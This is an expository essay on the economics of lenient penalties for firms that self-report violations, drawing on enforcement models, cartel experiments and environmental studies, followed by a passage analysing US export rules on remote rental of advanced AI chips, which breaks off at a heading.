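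Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can lower the penalty for people who confess without weakening deterrence. In their basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and the authority examines some of them at random. Someone commits the act if the benefit is at least the expected penalty, which is the probability of being examined, *p*, times the penalty, *s*. If violators can instead confess and pay exactly *p* × *s*, the expected penalty is unchanged, so the same people commit the act, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess.

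Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms, examines a fifth of them at a cost of $10,000 each, and fines each violator it catches $1 million. The expected penalty is $200,000, and 100 firms expect to make more than that from a violation. The agency spends $2 million on 200 examinations, catches about 20 violators, and collects $20 million. If it instead lets firms confess for $200,000, the same 100 firms violate the rules, all of them confess, and it still collects $20 million. It then examines a fifth of the other 900 firms, which costs $1.8 million instead of $2 million.

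In this model, self-reporting saves only a tenth of the budget, because the agency has to keep examining firms that report nothing. If it stopped, *p* would fall to zero and no firm would report itself.

Kaplow and Shavell found further advantages to self-reporting. Firms that dislike risk prefer a sure payment to the risk of a larger one. The government can also threaten prison for those who stay silent, and rarely has to pay to imprison anyone. But processing reports costs money too. In the example, self-reporting saves money overall only if handling each payment costs less than $2,500, which is a decent argument for BIS's quick track for minor violations.

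The discount in the example is 80 percent. In general it has to be 1 − *p*, so violations that are harder to detect need larger discounts. An agency that catches one violation in twenty-five would have to offer a 96 percent discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small given the actual risk of punishment, and a 50 percent discount on hard-to-find export violations fits that criticism.

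They also argued that where the authorities already know of an offense and are looking for the culprit, the discount should shrink as evidence builds up. OFAC's discount is closer to all-or-nothing, so Extreme Networks still got half off when it was days from exposure, even though the model would have justified only a very small discount.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added the value of early repair. Many violations keep doing damage until someone cleans them up. A firm that stays silent pays for the cleanup only if the government catches it, whereas a firm that reports always makes the repairs that are worth their cost. Undoing a shipment is harder than cleaning up a chemical spill, but an exporter can still stop the next shipment, as Unicat's new chief executive did with the pending Iranian deal.

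Innes also found that self-reporting lets the government impose stiffer penalties on non-reporters at no cost, so it can achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement effort.

### When a compliance program raises a firm's liability

Firms often have to spend money to discover their own violations, which the models so far leave out. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a problem with holding firms liable for every crime their employees commit. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the firm's liability, but it also increases that liability by producing records and witnesses that help the government prove the violations that still happen. If the second effect is larger, a firm that wants to save money won't monitor.

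*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees raises a firm's expected fines. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each violation with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't solve the problem, because the extra expected fines from monitoring rise with it, from $500,000 when the fine is $1 million to $5 million when it is $10 million.

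Even when monitoring saves a firm money, the firm may do too little of it. If monitoring cut violations from five to two and raised the chance of detecting each one only to 1/3, the firm's expected penalty would fall from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. The firm would save a third of a fine, while everyone else would be spared three violations.

#### Reducing liability for firms that police themselves

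Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for every violation, with a large reduction for firms that monitor properly, investigate suspicions and report what they find. Investigating and reporting are the main forms of cooperation, since the report gives the government the evidence to punish the employees responsible.

Suppose each violation does $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $500,000. A firm that monitors should pay $2 million for each violation the government learns of, so that with a 1/2 chance of detection it bears the full $1 million of harm on average. It expects to pay for one and a half violations, or $3 million, and monitoring brings the total to $3.5 million. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay one full penalty, so that penalty has to be at least $3.5 million to make monitoring worthwhile.

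The reduction must also be large enough to make the firm report a violation once it has found one, as the disclosure inequality requires. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, the government has an 80 percent chance of finding such a violation by itself, so a full penalty of $2.5 million would be enough. If that chance were 20 percent, the full penalty would have to be $10 million. A discount can therefore be large enough to make firms look for violations but far too small to make them report what they find.

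A firm that does everything right still pays $2 million per detected violation. Arlen and Kraakman favor this because a firm that could escape all liability would have less reason to leave a risky line of business or scrap bonuses that tempt its sales staff to break the rules. Courts are badly placed to judge such choices, and firms choose better when they bear the cost of violations. If firms were paid to report, they could profit from the misconduct and again from reporting it.

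They also suggest giving separate credit for monitoring and for reporting. If the credit is all or nothing, a firm that doubts it can meet one duty may give up on both. OFAC treats the two separately, though only disclosure earns a fixed discount.

#### Firms that don't know whether they comply

Arlen and Kraakman consider employees who break the law on purpose. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider a firm that may be violating complicated rules by accident, which is closer to what happened at Bosch. Their real-world example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which reviewed its own operations at considerable expense and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapor. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never otherwise have known about.

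Suppose a problem does $1 million of harm, and the regulator finds it 30 percent of the time if the firm has audited itself and 15 percent of the time if it hasn't. A fine of $3.33 million gives a firm that has found the problem the right incentive to fix it, because the expected fine then equals the harm. But a firm that never looked expects to pay only $500,000, so finding and fixing the problem would save it only half the value of the harm prevented. And if the problem turns out to be too expensive to fix, the audit has doubled the firm's expected fine.

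Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution is to double the fine to $6.67 million for firms that didn't investigate. A regulator usually can't observe how hard a firm looked, so they propose three substitutes:

- **Disclosure.** Only a firm that has investigated has anything to disclose. The regulator could charge $1 million for a disclosed problem and $6.67 million for one it finds itself, a discount of 85 percent.
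- **How the regulator found out.** Audits leave documents behind, so the regulator could charge less when it finds a problem through the firm's own papers. In their numerical example, a fine of eight times the harm applies when there are no such papers. The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require four-thirds.
- **What the firm would have fixed.** The regulator could add a fine for problems that any firm would have repaired if it had known about them.

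The last idea would fall hardest on firms that never audit, which BIS's rule on deliberate silence leaves alone.

Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of relying on disclosure because a firm might report its minor problems, hoping the regulator will then leave it alone, and keep quiet about the serious ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator can address this by continuing to examine firms that report minor problems, though this uses up some of the savings from disclosure.

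### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

If the penalty for a firm that reports itself is below *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability of being caught and *s* is the penalty if caught, the expected penalty for breaking the law falls. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the penalty for self-reporting equal to *p* × *s*, but an agency doesn't know *p* and has to offer one discount to firms with very different chances of being caught.

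Suppose the penalty is $1 million and a firm's chance of getting caught is equally likely to be 10 percent or 60 percent, but the firm learns which only after the violation. Without leniency, it expects to pay $350,000. If it can confess and pay $500,000 instead, it will confess when the chance is 60 percent and stay silent when it is 10 percent, which lowers its expected cost to $300,000. Being able to decide after learning the chance is therefore worth $50,000 to a firm considering a violation.

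The standard reply is to raise the penalty for silence. If that penalty rises to $2 million and confessing still costs $500,000, the firm again expects to pay $350,000. This works only if the law allows the higher penalty and the firm can pay it. BIS's 2024 rule also raised penalties for firms that disclose, so it encourages disclosure less than raising only the penalty for silence would.

Leniency can also strengthen deterrence when several people know about a violation. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, studied penalty reductions that depend on who confesses first. Each member of a group then has reason to fear that another will confess first, and the resulting race to confess speeds detection and strengthens deterrence. An exporter and its distributor might be in this position. So might a firm and an employee who could collect a whistleblower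 award, although the employee would be seeking a reward rather than a lighter penalty.

### Managers with something to hide

The inequality includes only the firm's costs, but the person deciding whether to disclose may also face personal consequences. Suppose disclosure would save the company $1 million but send its sales director to prison. If the sales director has a say, the company will stay silent even if it is offered a bigger discount. The Justice Department's condition that firms identify everyone involved makes this conflict worse.

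Arlen and Kraakman assume that firms maximize profits, but they concede that managers of public companies do so imperfectly, because managers bear much of the burden of policing but don't directly pay the company's fines. They argue that this weakens every kind of corporate liability without changing which kind is best, and that the remedy is to add incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or bounties for employees who report. That seems right, but it means that corporate discounts may do little where executives are implicated. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) also doubts that civil liability and pay arrangements much affect how managers behave.

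A bounty also helps because managers who expect an employee to report the violation will estimate *p* at close to one, and staying silent then no longer protects them.

### Programs built for show

A firm may want its employees and the government to believe it has a strict compliance program without paying for one. Arlen and Kraakman explain why employees may not believe the firm. In their example, if employees believe the firm is monitoring, only three of them break the law. The firm is then better off not monitoring, because it expects to pay 0.6 of a fine instead of 1.5. Employees can work this out too, so announcing a program doesn't deter them.

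Their solution is to make the reduced penalty depend on monitoring that actually took place. The firm then has a reason to monitor even after the announcement has deterred employees. Employees often can't tell whether anyone listens to recorded phone calls, but a court can ask for the recordings and the review logs. The court only has to decide whether the firm skipped a measure that would have been worth its cost, not work out the perfect program.

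This depends on officials recognizing sham programs. In the example above, if a sham program costs $100,000 and reduces the penalty from $3.5 million to $2 million half the time, the firm expects to pay $2.85 million in total, compared with $3.5 million for a real program. Raising the full penalty to $4.8 million would remove the sham's advantage. But if the sham worked every time, no increase would help, because the firm would never pay the full penalty.

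Agencies can also reserve the full discount for firms that report actual violations, since a sham program rarely finds any. But an honest firm then loses part of its credit if it looked hard and found nothing, or found the problem a week after the government did. Other firms may spend too much on monitoring just to find violations before the government does.

### Predictions that data can test

According to these models, a firm discloses when it knows of the violation, the people deciding are not protecting themselves, and the expected cost of disclosing is below the expected cost of silence. Nobody can observe a firm's private estimate of *p*, but researchers can observe things that should change it. The models make the following predictions, some of which experiments and field studies have tested:

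1. **Disclosures rise when detection becomes more likely**, even if the discount stays the same. They should increase after inspections, subpoenas to competitors or larger whistleblower awards.
2. **A larger discount brings in firms with a lower risk of getting caught.** Ignoring other costs, raising it from 50 to 75 percent should win over firms that put their risk between 25 and 50 percent, and hardly any others.
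3. **Raising all penalties in proportion has little effect on disclosure.** In the second row of the table of ten sales, doubling both penalties lowers the break-even chance only from 50 to 44 percent.
4. **Disclosures fall when credit becomes less certain**, or when firms that get caught receive bigger discounts for cooperating.
5. **Disclosures are more common after a change of owner or senior management**, because the new people have less to fear.
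6. **Firms audit themselves more when they get credit for what they find.** Heavier fines without such credit could lead them to audit less.
7. **If firms disclose selectively, disclosed violations are less serious** than the ones that inspectors find in similar firms.
8. **If programs are mostly for show, random inspections find as many violations** in firms with a program as in similar firms without one.
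9. **If the discount is well set, the total number of violations does not rise** after the agency introduces it. A count of disclosures can't test this, because it goes up both when firms become more honest and when they break more rules. Random inspections can.

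## Experiments and field studies of leniency for self-reporting

The published sanctions cases leave out disclosures that were resolved without publicity and violations that nobody found, so they can't show whether leniency works. Researchers have better data on price-fixing cartels and polluting factories, which can also confess in return for a lower penalty. Economists can also run laboratory experiments in which they observe every cartel that forms, including those an authority would have missed.

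### Cartels in the laboratory

A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree to keep prices up. Under a typical leniency program, the first member to confess pays no fine, and later ones may get a reduced fine. In laboratory experiments on these programs, students play the firms for small amounts of money.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had 156 students in Amsterdam play a pricing game in groups of three for at least 20 rounds. In each round, every student picked a price from 101 to 110. The student with the lowest price won the whole market and earned the difference between that price and 100, so competition should have pushed everyone down to 101. Most groups could discuss prices beforehand if all three members agreed to, and groups that did so counted as cartels. Some of these groups faced no penalty.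 Others had a 15 percent chance of detection in each round, with a fine of a tenth of their revenue. The rest faced the same risk, but members could report their cartel. The first to report paid no fine, and the second paid half.

With no penalty, groups formed cartels 47 percent of the time. Fines cut this to 27 percent, and leniency cut it to 13 percent. Members undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of the cartels that formed under leniency, compared with about 75 percent in the other groups, and none of these cartels lasted more than one round. With leniency, prices were above the competitive level 16 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under fines alone.

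Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) got a less encouraging result on prices in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*. Their 390 subjects, in Stockholm and Rome, played in pairs and chose prices from 0 to 12. In theory, competing firms would charge 3, while a perfect cartel would charge 9 and earn each member 180 points a round. Each round, a cartel had a 10 percent chance of being detected, in which case each member was fined 200 points. A player could secretly report the cartel before seeing the partner's price, and so could cheat on the cartel and report it at the same time. In one version, the only player to report also received the partner's fine as a reward.

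| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that pairs were in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency more than halved the time that pairs spent in cartels compared with fines alone, yet the average price was about the same as with no enforcement because the surviving cartels charged more. Under fines alone, players sometimes reported their own cartel, losing 200 points themselves, to punish a partner who had undercut them. They did this in 29 percent of the cases where only the partner had cheated. When the researchers removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6, so the threat of a report that would hurt both players seems to have held cartels together.

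Under leniency, most players who cheated also confessed, and a long price war usually followed. Bigoni and colleagues think that fear of a price war kept other players loyal to the cartel. Part of the high cartel price is an artifact, because a confession formally ended the cartel, so the low prices in the price war that followed didn't count as cartel prices.

With the reward, players formed 120 cartels, and in 118 of them somebody reported in the first round. Average prices were well below those in the other versions. But players tried to form cartels slightly more often than under leniency without a reward, apparently because they hoped to lure a partner into one and collect the money. No pair took turns at reporting, which would have made the scheme worthless to the authorities.

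In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), groups of three played a single round. As Bigoni and colleagues describe it, leniency reduced cartels compared with fines alone, but a reward did not reduce them further. In all three experiments, leniency discouraged people from forming cartels, but the results for rewards and prices differed. Differences in how players were matched may explain some of this. The Amsterdam groups stayed together throughout, so a group that lost trust early may never have regained it, whereas Bigoni's players regularly got new partners and could try again.

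The effect of leniency also seems to depend on what the players can say to one another. In both the Amsterdam experiment and Bigoni's, cartel members could exchange only price proposals. In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2020), subjects could write whatever they liked, and leniency had little effect. People who can make promises and explain themselves may have less reason to fear each other. Real conspirators can talk freely, so this result weakens the case for relying on the earlier experiments.

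Sanctions violations don't involve a cartel price, so the findings on prices matter less here than the findings on confessions. But the price findings are a reason not to judge leniency by how many confessions it produces. In Bigoni's experiment, members reported the cartel in 9 percent of the relevant rounds under fines alone and in 51 percent under leniency, and customers still paid no less than they would have with no enforcement.

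The students in Bigoni's experiment played for about 25 euros. None could go to prison, and none needed a superior's permission to confess. They also knew their exact chance of detection, which a real firm has to guess.

### Cartels that the authorities caught

Outside the laboratory, researchers see only detected cartels. If the number detected rises after a new leniency program, the authorities may have become better at finding cartels, or there may be more cartels.

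*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) dealt with this by looking at how the number of detected cartels changed after the Justice Department strengthened its leniency program in 1993. If the new program helped to expose existing cartels, discoveries should have risen immediately. If it also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should later have fallen because there were fewer cartels to find. Miller tested this on every cartel indictment and similar charging document over a 20-year span, and the data fit both effects. The argument is clever but indirect, since anything else that exposed many cartels in the mid-1990s and left fewer to find later would have produced the same pattern.

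Europe's first program, from 1996, seems to have done less. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) found that it gave investigators better information and shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no evidence that it broke up cartels. The study's sample was small, covering 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003, according to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014).

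The American and European findings may differ because the programs did. *Delays in Leniency Application* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) explains that the European Commission's 1996 program left the size of the first applicant's reduction to the Commission's discretion and excluded ringleaders from full immunity. In 2002 the Commission made full immunity automatic for the first applicant and opened it to ringleaders who had not coerced others. The average delay then fell from 20 months to nine, measured from the end of a cartel to a firm's application or, if no firm had applied, to the end of the investigation or the old program. The shorter delay fits the prediction of economic models that firms come forward more readily when the credit is certain.

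The most careful European comparison is *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024). Spain introduced its leniency program in 2008, twelve years after the European Union, so purely Spanish cartels and cartels that affected trade between countries could each serve as a comparison group for the other. The data covered 243 cases, 151 from the European Commission and 92 from the Spanish authority.

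Borrell and colleagues measured how long detected cartels had lasted. The average roughly doubled soon after a leniency program began, then fell to less than half its original level in the long run. Theory predicts the initial rise because the least stable cartels dissolve as soon as the program starts, often undetected, which leaves the more stable, long-lived ones to be discovered. Later, the program also shortens the lives of new cartels.

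The researchers read the long-run result as a sign that leniency also discourages new cartels. That is plausible, but they concede that they can't tell what happened to undetected cartels. If leniency breaks up weak cartels and leads strong ones to hide better, the detected cartels would also look short-lived.

Studies also disagree about whether confessions save the authorities work, which is the main reason to offer leniency in the basic economic model. Brenner found shorter investigations. A later study compared all three versions of the European program and found no significant difference in the length of investigations. Borrell and colleagues found weak evidence that investigations became longer, perhaps because confessing firms hand over so much material.

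#### The later fall in applications

Leniency applications have fallen in many countries since about the mid-2010s. One proposed cause is private lawsuits. Immunity protects a firm from the fine, but the cartel's customers can still sue for compensation, and a confession helps them. Because of this concern, Gärtner and Zhou excluded applications made after April 2008, when the European Commission published proposals to make such suits easier. Damages are a further loss that a firm risks by confessing, like the legal fees and bad publicity that follow a sanctions disclosure, and a bigger discount on the fine would not reduce them.

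A more encouraging explanation is that leniency worked and there are fewer cartels left to report. A third is that authorities came to depend on it. Of the 104 European cases in Borrell and colleagues' data that fell under the leniency program, 75 began with an application. An authority that spends its time on firms that report themselves has less time to find the others, and once firms notice this, they have less reason to report. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of applications alone. *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD, recommends that authorities avoid relying too much on leniency and combine it with other ways of detecting cartels and with severe sanctions.

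### Is there a race to confess?

Antitrust officials often describe leniency as a race, because only the first firm to report gets full immunity and each has to worry that another will report first. *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* distinguishes this worry from the fear that the authorities will win a conviction without any cartel member's help. The distinction matters here because a firm that violated sanctions alone has only the second fear.

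Suppose a firm would pay $1 million if caught and $500,000 if it confessed, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of catching it without help. A firm that acted alone expects silence to cost $100,000, so it keeps quiet. If the firm has a partner, there might be a 50 percent chance that the partner confesses and the firm pays the full $1 million. If the partner stays silent, the firm still runs the 10 percent risk. Silence now costs $550,000 on average, so the firm should confess, even though the authorities' chance of catching it without help is still 10 percent.

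Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, found much the same thing in a later laboratory experiment. With leniency, a high fine strongly discouraged cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting one itself. The researchers attributed this mostly to distrust, or each player's fear that the partner would cheat and report. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more. The experiment did not include offenders who act alone, but they have no partner to distrust, so they presumably respond mainly to the chance of detection.

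Real cartel members seem to be in less of a hurry than the officials suggest. Gärtner and Zhou looked at 78 European cartels in which at least one firm applied for leniency. More than three-quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had already collapsed, and nearly 40 percent came at least a year after. A firm could wait because it stayed eligible until another member or the Commission exposed the cartel, and applying would have drawn attention to a cartel that might never be discovered. Gärtner and Zhou add that officials have a motive to exaggerate the race to apply, since leniency works better if firms believe they are in one.

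More than half of the first applications came after a dawn raid, a surprise inspection in which officials search a company's premises for evidence. The Commission already knew about the cartel by then, and OFAC would not accept a report made that late as a voluntary self-disclosure. So even though cartel members have good reason to distrust one another, many confessed only after an investigation had begun.

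### Polluters that report themselves

A factory that breaks an environmental law usually has no co-conspirators, and in this respect it resembles an exporter more than a cartel member does. Researchers also have data on factory inspections, but they rarely have such data for exporters.

Most of the research concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. The EPA can reduce or waive the punitive part of the fine for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation. In return, the company commits to policing itself in future, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

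#### Who discloses, and what

Short and Toffel, who have studied the policy repeatedly, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. In 2007, the economist Sarah Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities were also more likely to disclose if regulators inspected them often.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies disclose. It concluded that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

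The comparison group may explain the conflicting results. It consisted entirely of companies found breaking an environmental law during the same two years. Inspectors probably caught many of them, so the group would have had many inspections. If inspections also prompt disclosure, both groups would have had more inspections than the average company, and comparing them could hide the effect. The studies that did find an effect have a different weakness, because inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect problems, and facilities with more problems have more to disclose. Still, most of this evidence agrees with the timing of cartel confessions.

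The study of 551 companies also found that they were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements, such as failing to file paperwork, than for serious emissions or permit violations. Large companies used it more than small ones. This pattern fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's worry about selective disclosure. It could also have an innocent cause, since missing paperwork is easy for a company to find and cheap to fix.

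In sanctions enforcement, too, a rise in disclosures may consist mostly of minor violations. The increase BIS reported after its 2023 policy change is more informative than most such figures because it includes only disclosures of significant violations.

#### Whether disclosers behave better afterward

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) followed facilities that had used the Audit Policy, concentrating on the Clean Air Act. On average, these facilities later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less, a reward not listed in any penalty schedule. But the researchers found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities with clean past records, and none at those with a history of problems.

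These results are only partly encouraging. Well-run facilities seem to keep their promises to self-police, and regulators seem to have recognized which facilities those were, but the facilities most in need of improvement did not measurably improve. Facilities were also not randomly assigned to disclose, so a conscientious new manager might have both reported a plant's violations and reduced its accidents without any help from the policy.

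Stafford also found that regulators inspected disclosing facilities less, but in her data facilities with poor records benefited more from this than those with good ones. The two studies cover different laws, and their results may differ only because the inspectors did. If her pattern is the more typical one, a facility with a poor record could report a paperwork error and be inspected less. That would be a real drawback, because inspections appear to be one reason facilities disclose.

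Toffel and Short explain why regulators might learn more from a disclosure than from other displays of good intentions. A signal separates good firms from bad ones only if it is too burdensome for the bad ones to fake. Codes of conduct and most voluntary environmental programs place almost no burden on firms that join, and Toffel and Short cite a review of many such programs in which members did no better than non-members. Confessing to a violation is burdensome enough that fewer firms will do it for show. The same reasoning suggests that OFAC and BIS learn more from a firm's disclosures than from its compliance manual.

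### Whether disclosers pay less in bribery cases

Foreign bribery cases seem well suited to testing whether disclosure lowers the penalty, because settlements often state the size of the bribe. In *Punishing the Penitent*, Hinchey (2011) compared fines with bribes in American cases and concluded that companies that disclosed paid more per dollar of bribe than companies that did not.

That result would be damning if the two groups were otherwise alike, but a simple ratio can't show that they were. Fines also depend on the profit from the bribe, the seniority of the people involved and how long the scheme lasted. A small bribe that won a large contract produces a high ratio whether or not the company confessed. The sanctions cases have the same problem, since OFAC's fixed sum per violation gave Extreme Networks a high ratio even though it had disclosed.

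Controlling for the gravity of the offense would help only partly, because prosecutors describe gravity in documents that they negotiate with the company. A company that disclosed and cooperated may have given prosecutors a fuller account of its misconduct, which could make its case look worse in those documents than that of a company that revealed as little as it could. Published bribery settlements have the same gaps as published sanctions cases.

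### What a lone sanctions violator has to fear

The cartel evidence applies to sanctions only where another party to the violation could report it first. A foreign distributor could report an American exporter, but it may have no assets or customers in the United States and so little reason to seek American leniency. A bank that blocks a payment is legally required to report it, so it is not competing with anyone to report first.

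Employees are the more serious threat. A whistleblower who can collect up to 30 percent of what the government recovers is in a similar position to the players in Bigoni's experiment who were offered a reward, and who reported almost every cartel immediately. But real awards are a weaker incentive than this comparison suggests, because the players received their partner's whole fine, with certainty and within minutes, and did not have to find another job afterward.

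Without such a person, the environmental studies are the better guide, and they mostly suggest that inspections lead firms to disclose. Sanctions enforcement has little that resembles a routine factory inspection. The nearest equivalents are outside inquiries, like those that preceded the disclosures by Universities Space Research Association and Extreme Networks. Unicat's disclosure followed a change of chief executive, which suggests that firms also disclose for reasons other than fear of detection, though agencies can't control when a firm changes its leadership.

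CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* argues that ordinary corporate governance can undermine leniency policies where law enforcement is weak. Managers are supposed to serve shareholders, who can profit from breaking the law when violations are hard to detect and penalties are limited.

Sanctions violators also differ from cartel members in that they may not know they are breaking the rules. Every player in the laboratory experiments knew whether they were in a cartel, and real price-fixers generally know too. Bosch and IMG Academy apparently did not know they were breaking the rules, so no discount could have led either to self-report until someone had looked for violations.

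## What US law requires of companies that rent out AI computing

The cartels and polluters in those studies had broken a rule, so they had a violation to disclose. Until November 2026, a cloud provider that rented AI chips to a Chinese company usually had not broken one, because US law controlled where the chips went but mostly didn't cover who used them over the internet. A new BIS rule has changed that for large rentals in data centers outside the United States. Two broader measures, a proposal to require providers to identify their foreign customers and a bill on remote access, have not become law.

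### Why renting out a chip was not an export

When a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, it sends data to the chip and gets results back, but the chip stays in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity this way, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS treated software similarly, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could host a program on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

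In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer couldn't import Nvidia's H100 chips without a license, but it could rent thousands of them in a neighboring country without one. The Entity List didn't prevent this either, because a rental doesn't send any items to the listed company.

Sanctions reach further, since they generally bar services as well as goods. An American provider can't rent computing to anyone on OFAC's main list, however small the account. Microsoft itself disclosed violations in which its software and services had reached sanctioned customers, and it paid OFAC about $3 million in 2023. But the big Chinese AI developers have generally not been on that list, so sanctions did little to stop them from renting American computing.

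### The May 2025 statement on military and weapons uses

In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It created no new law but explained how existing rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence apply to training. The statement concerns training for developers based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the export regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A firm may need a license if it does any of the following:

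- sells chips to a foreign cloud provider that it knows will use them to train a model for such a developer;
- already has the chips and starts using them for that purpose;
- is a US person and gives support that it knows may assist the training.

In each case, the firm must also know that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

For an American cloud provider, the rule on support matters most because it covers services, including renting out computing. The provider can break this rule even if no chip crosses a border. The rule applies wherever the data center is located and to any amount of computing.

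The rule is narrow because it depends on the model's purpose. A developer can train a general language model for office work and later license it to a military intelligence agency, and the training run would look the same either way. BIS published separate guidance that month with warning signs and checks for companies dealing in advanced chips, but a provider that made every check might still not know what the model was for.

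### The rule of November 2026

The new rule's requirements depend on who the customer is and how much computing it gets. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, while the public can still comment until January 19, 2027. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout because an executive order replaced the older term.

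The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A firm now needs a license to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it, or transfer it within a foreign country if the firm knows the chip is for a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there, as with the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. It covers indirect access too, such as through a reseller. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

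The rule still regulates chips, not the rental of computing power. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is slightly imprecise. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position but does not entirely overturn it.

A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia has not been exported, and the shipment is not an in-country transfer, which BIS's regulations define as one within a foreign country. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". So a Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of chips in Virginia without a license, unless the provider knows of a military intelligence or weapons use.

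#### What counts as knowledge

Under BIS's regulations, knowing something includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a firm consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided learning them. A provider would probably meet this standard if it rented 2,000 chips to a new company in Singapore, saw that a Beijing developer was paying the bills, and asked no questions.

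A provider that asked sensible questions and received forged ownership papers probably would not violate this rule, though OFAC could still fine it under sanctions law. Under the rule, a provider may also have no violation to disclose until it learns who its customer really is.

#### How much computing is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes about 758 of them to reach the threshold. The other figures in this table also come from the manufacturers' published speeds:

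| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | About 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| AMD MI300X | About 20,900 | About 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough to exceed the threshold. A single rack of its successor, Rubin, comes to between 10 million and 14 million, depending on which of Nvidia's speed figures one uses. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

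A customer that stays under the threshold can still do serious work, such as training a modest model, if it is willing to wait longer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have about the same TPP as the H100. That is 2.7 times the threshold. But the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, so a customer with 758 such chips, just under the threshold, could have done the same work in about five months instead of two.

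A rental split among several sites can still exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites that each rent 300 H100s to a Chinese customer provide about 4.7 million TPP apiece. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the provider needs a license. A customer that rents 300 chips from each of three unrelated providers seems to stay below the threshold, though it would struggle to use them for a single training run.

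It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as computing provided to "companies". If each customer has its own limit, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license, but if BIS adds customers together, renting that many to each of just two would require one. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how it is aggregated key issues for industry to raise in its comments.

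#### Later changes of use

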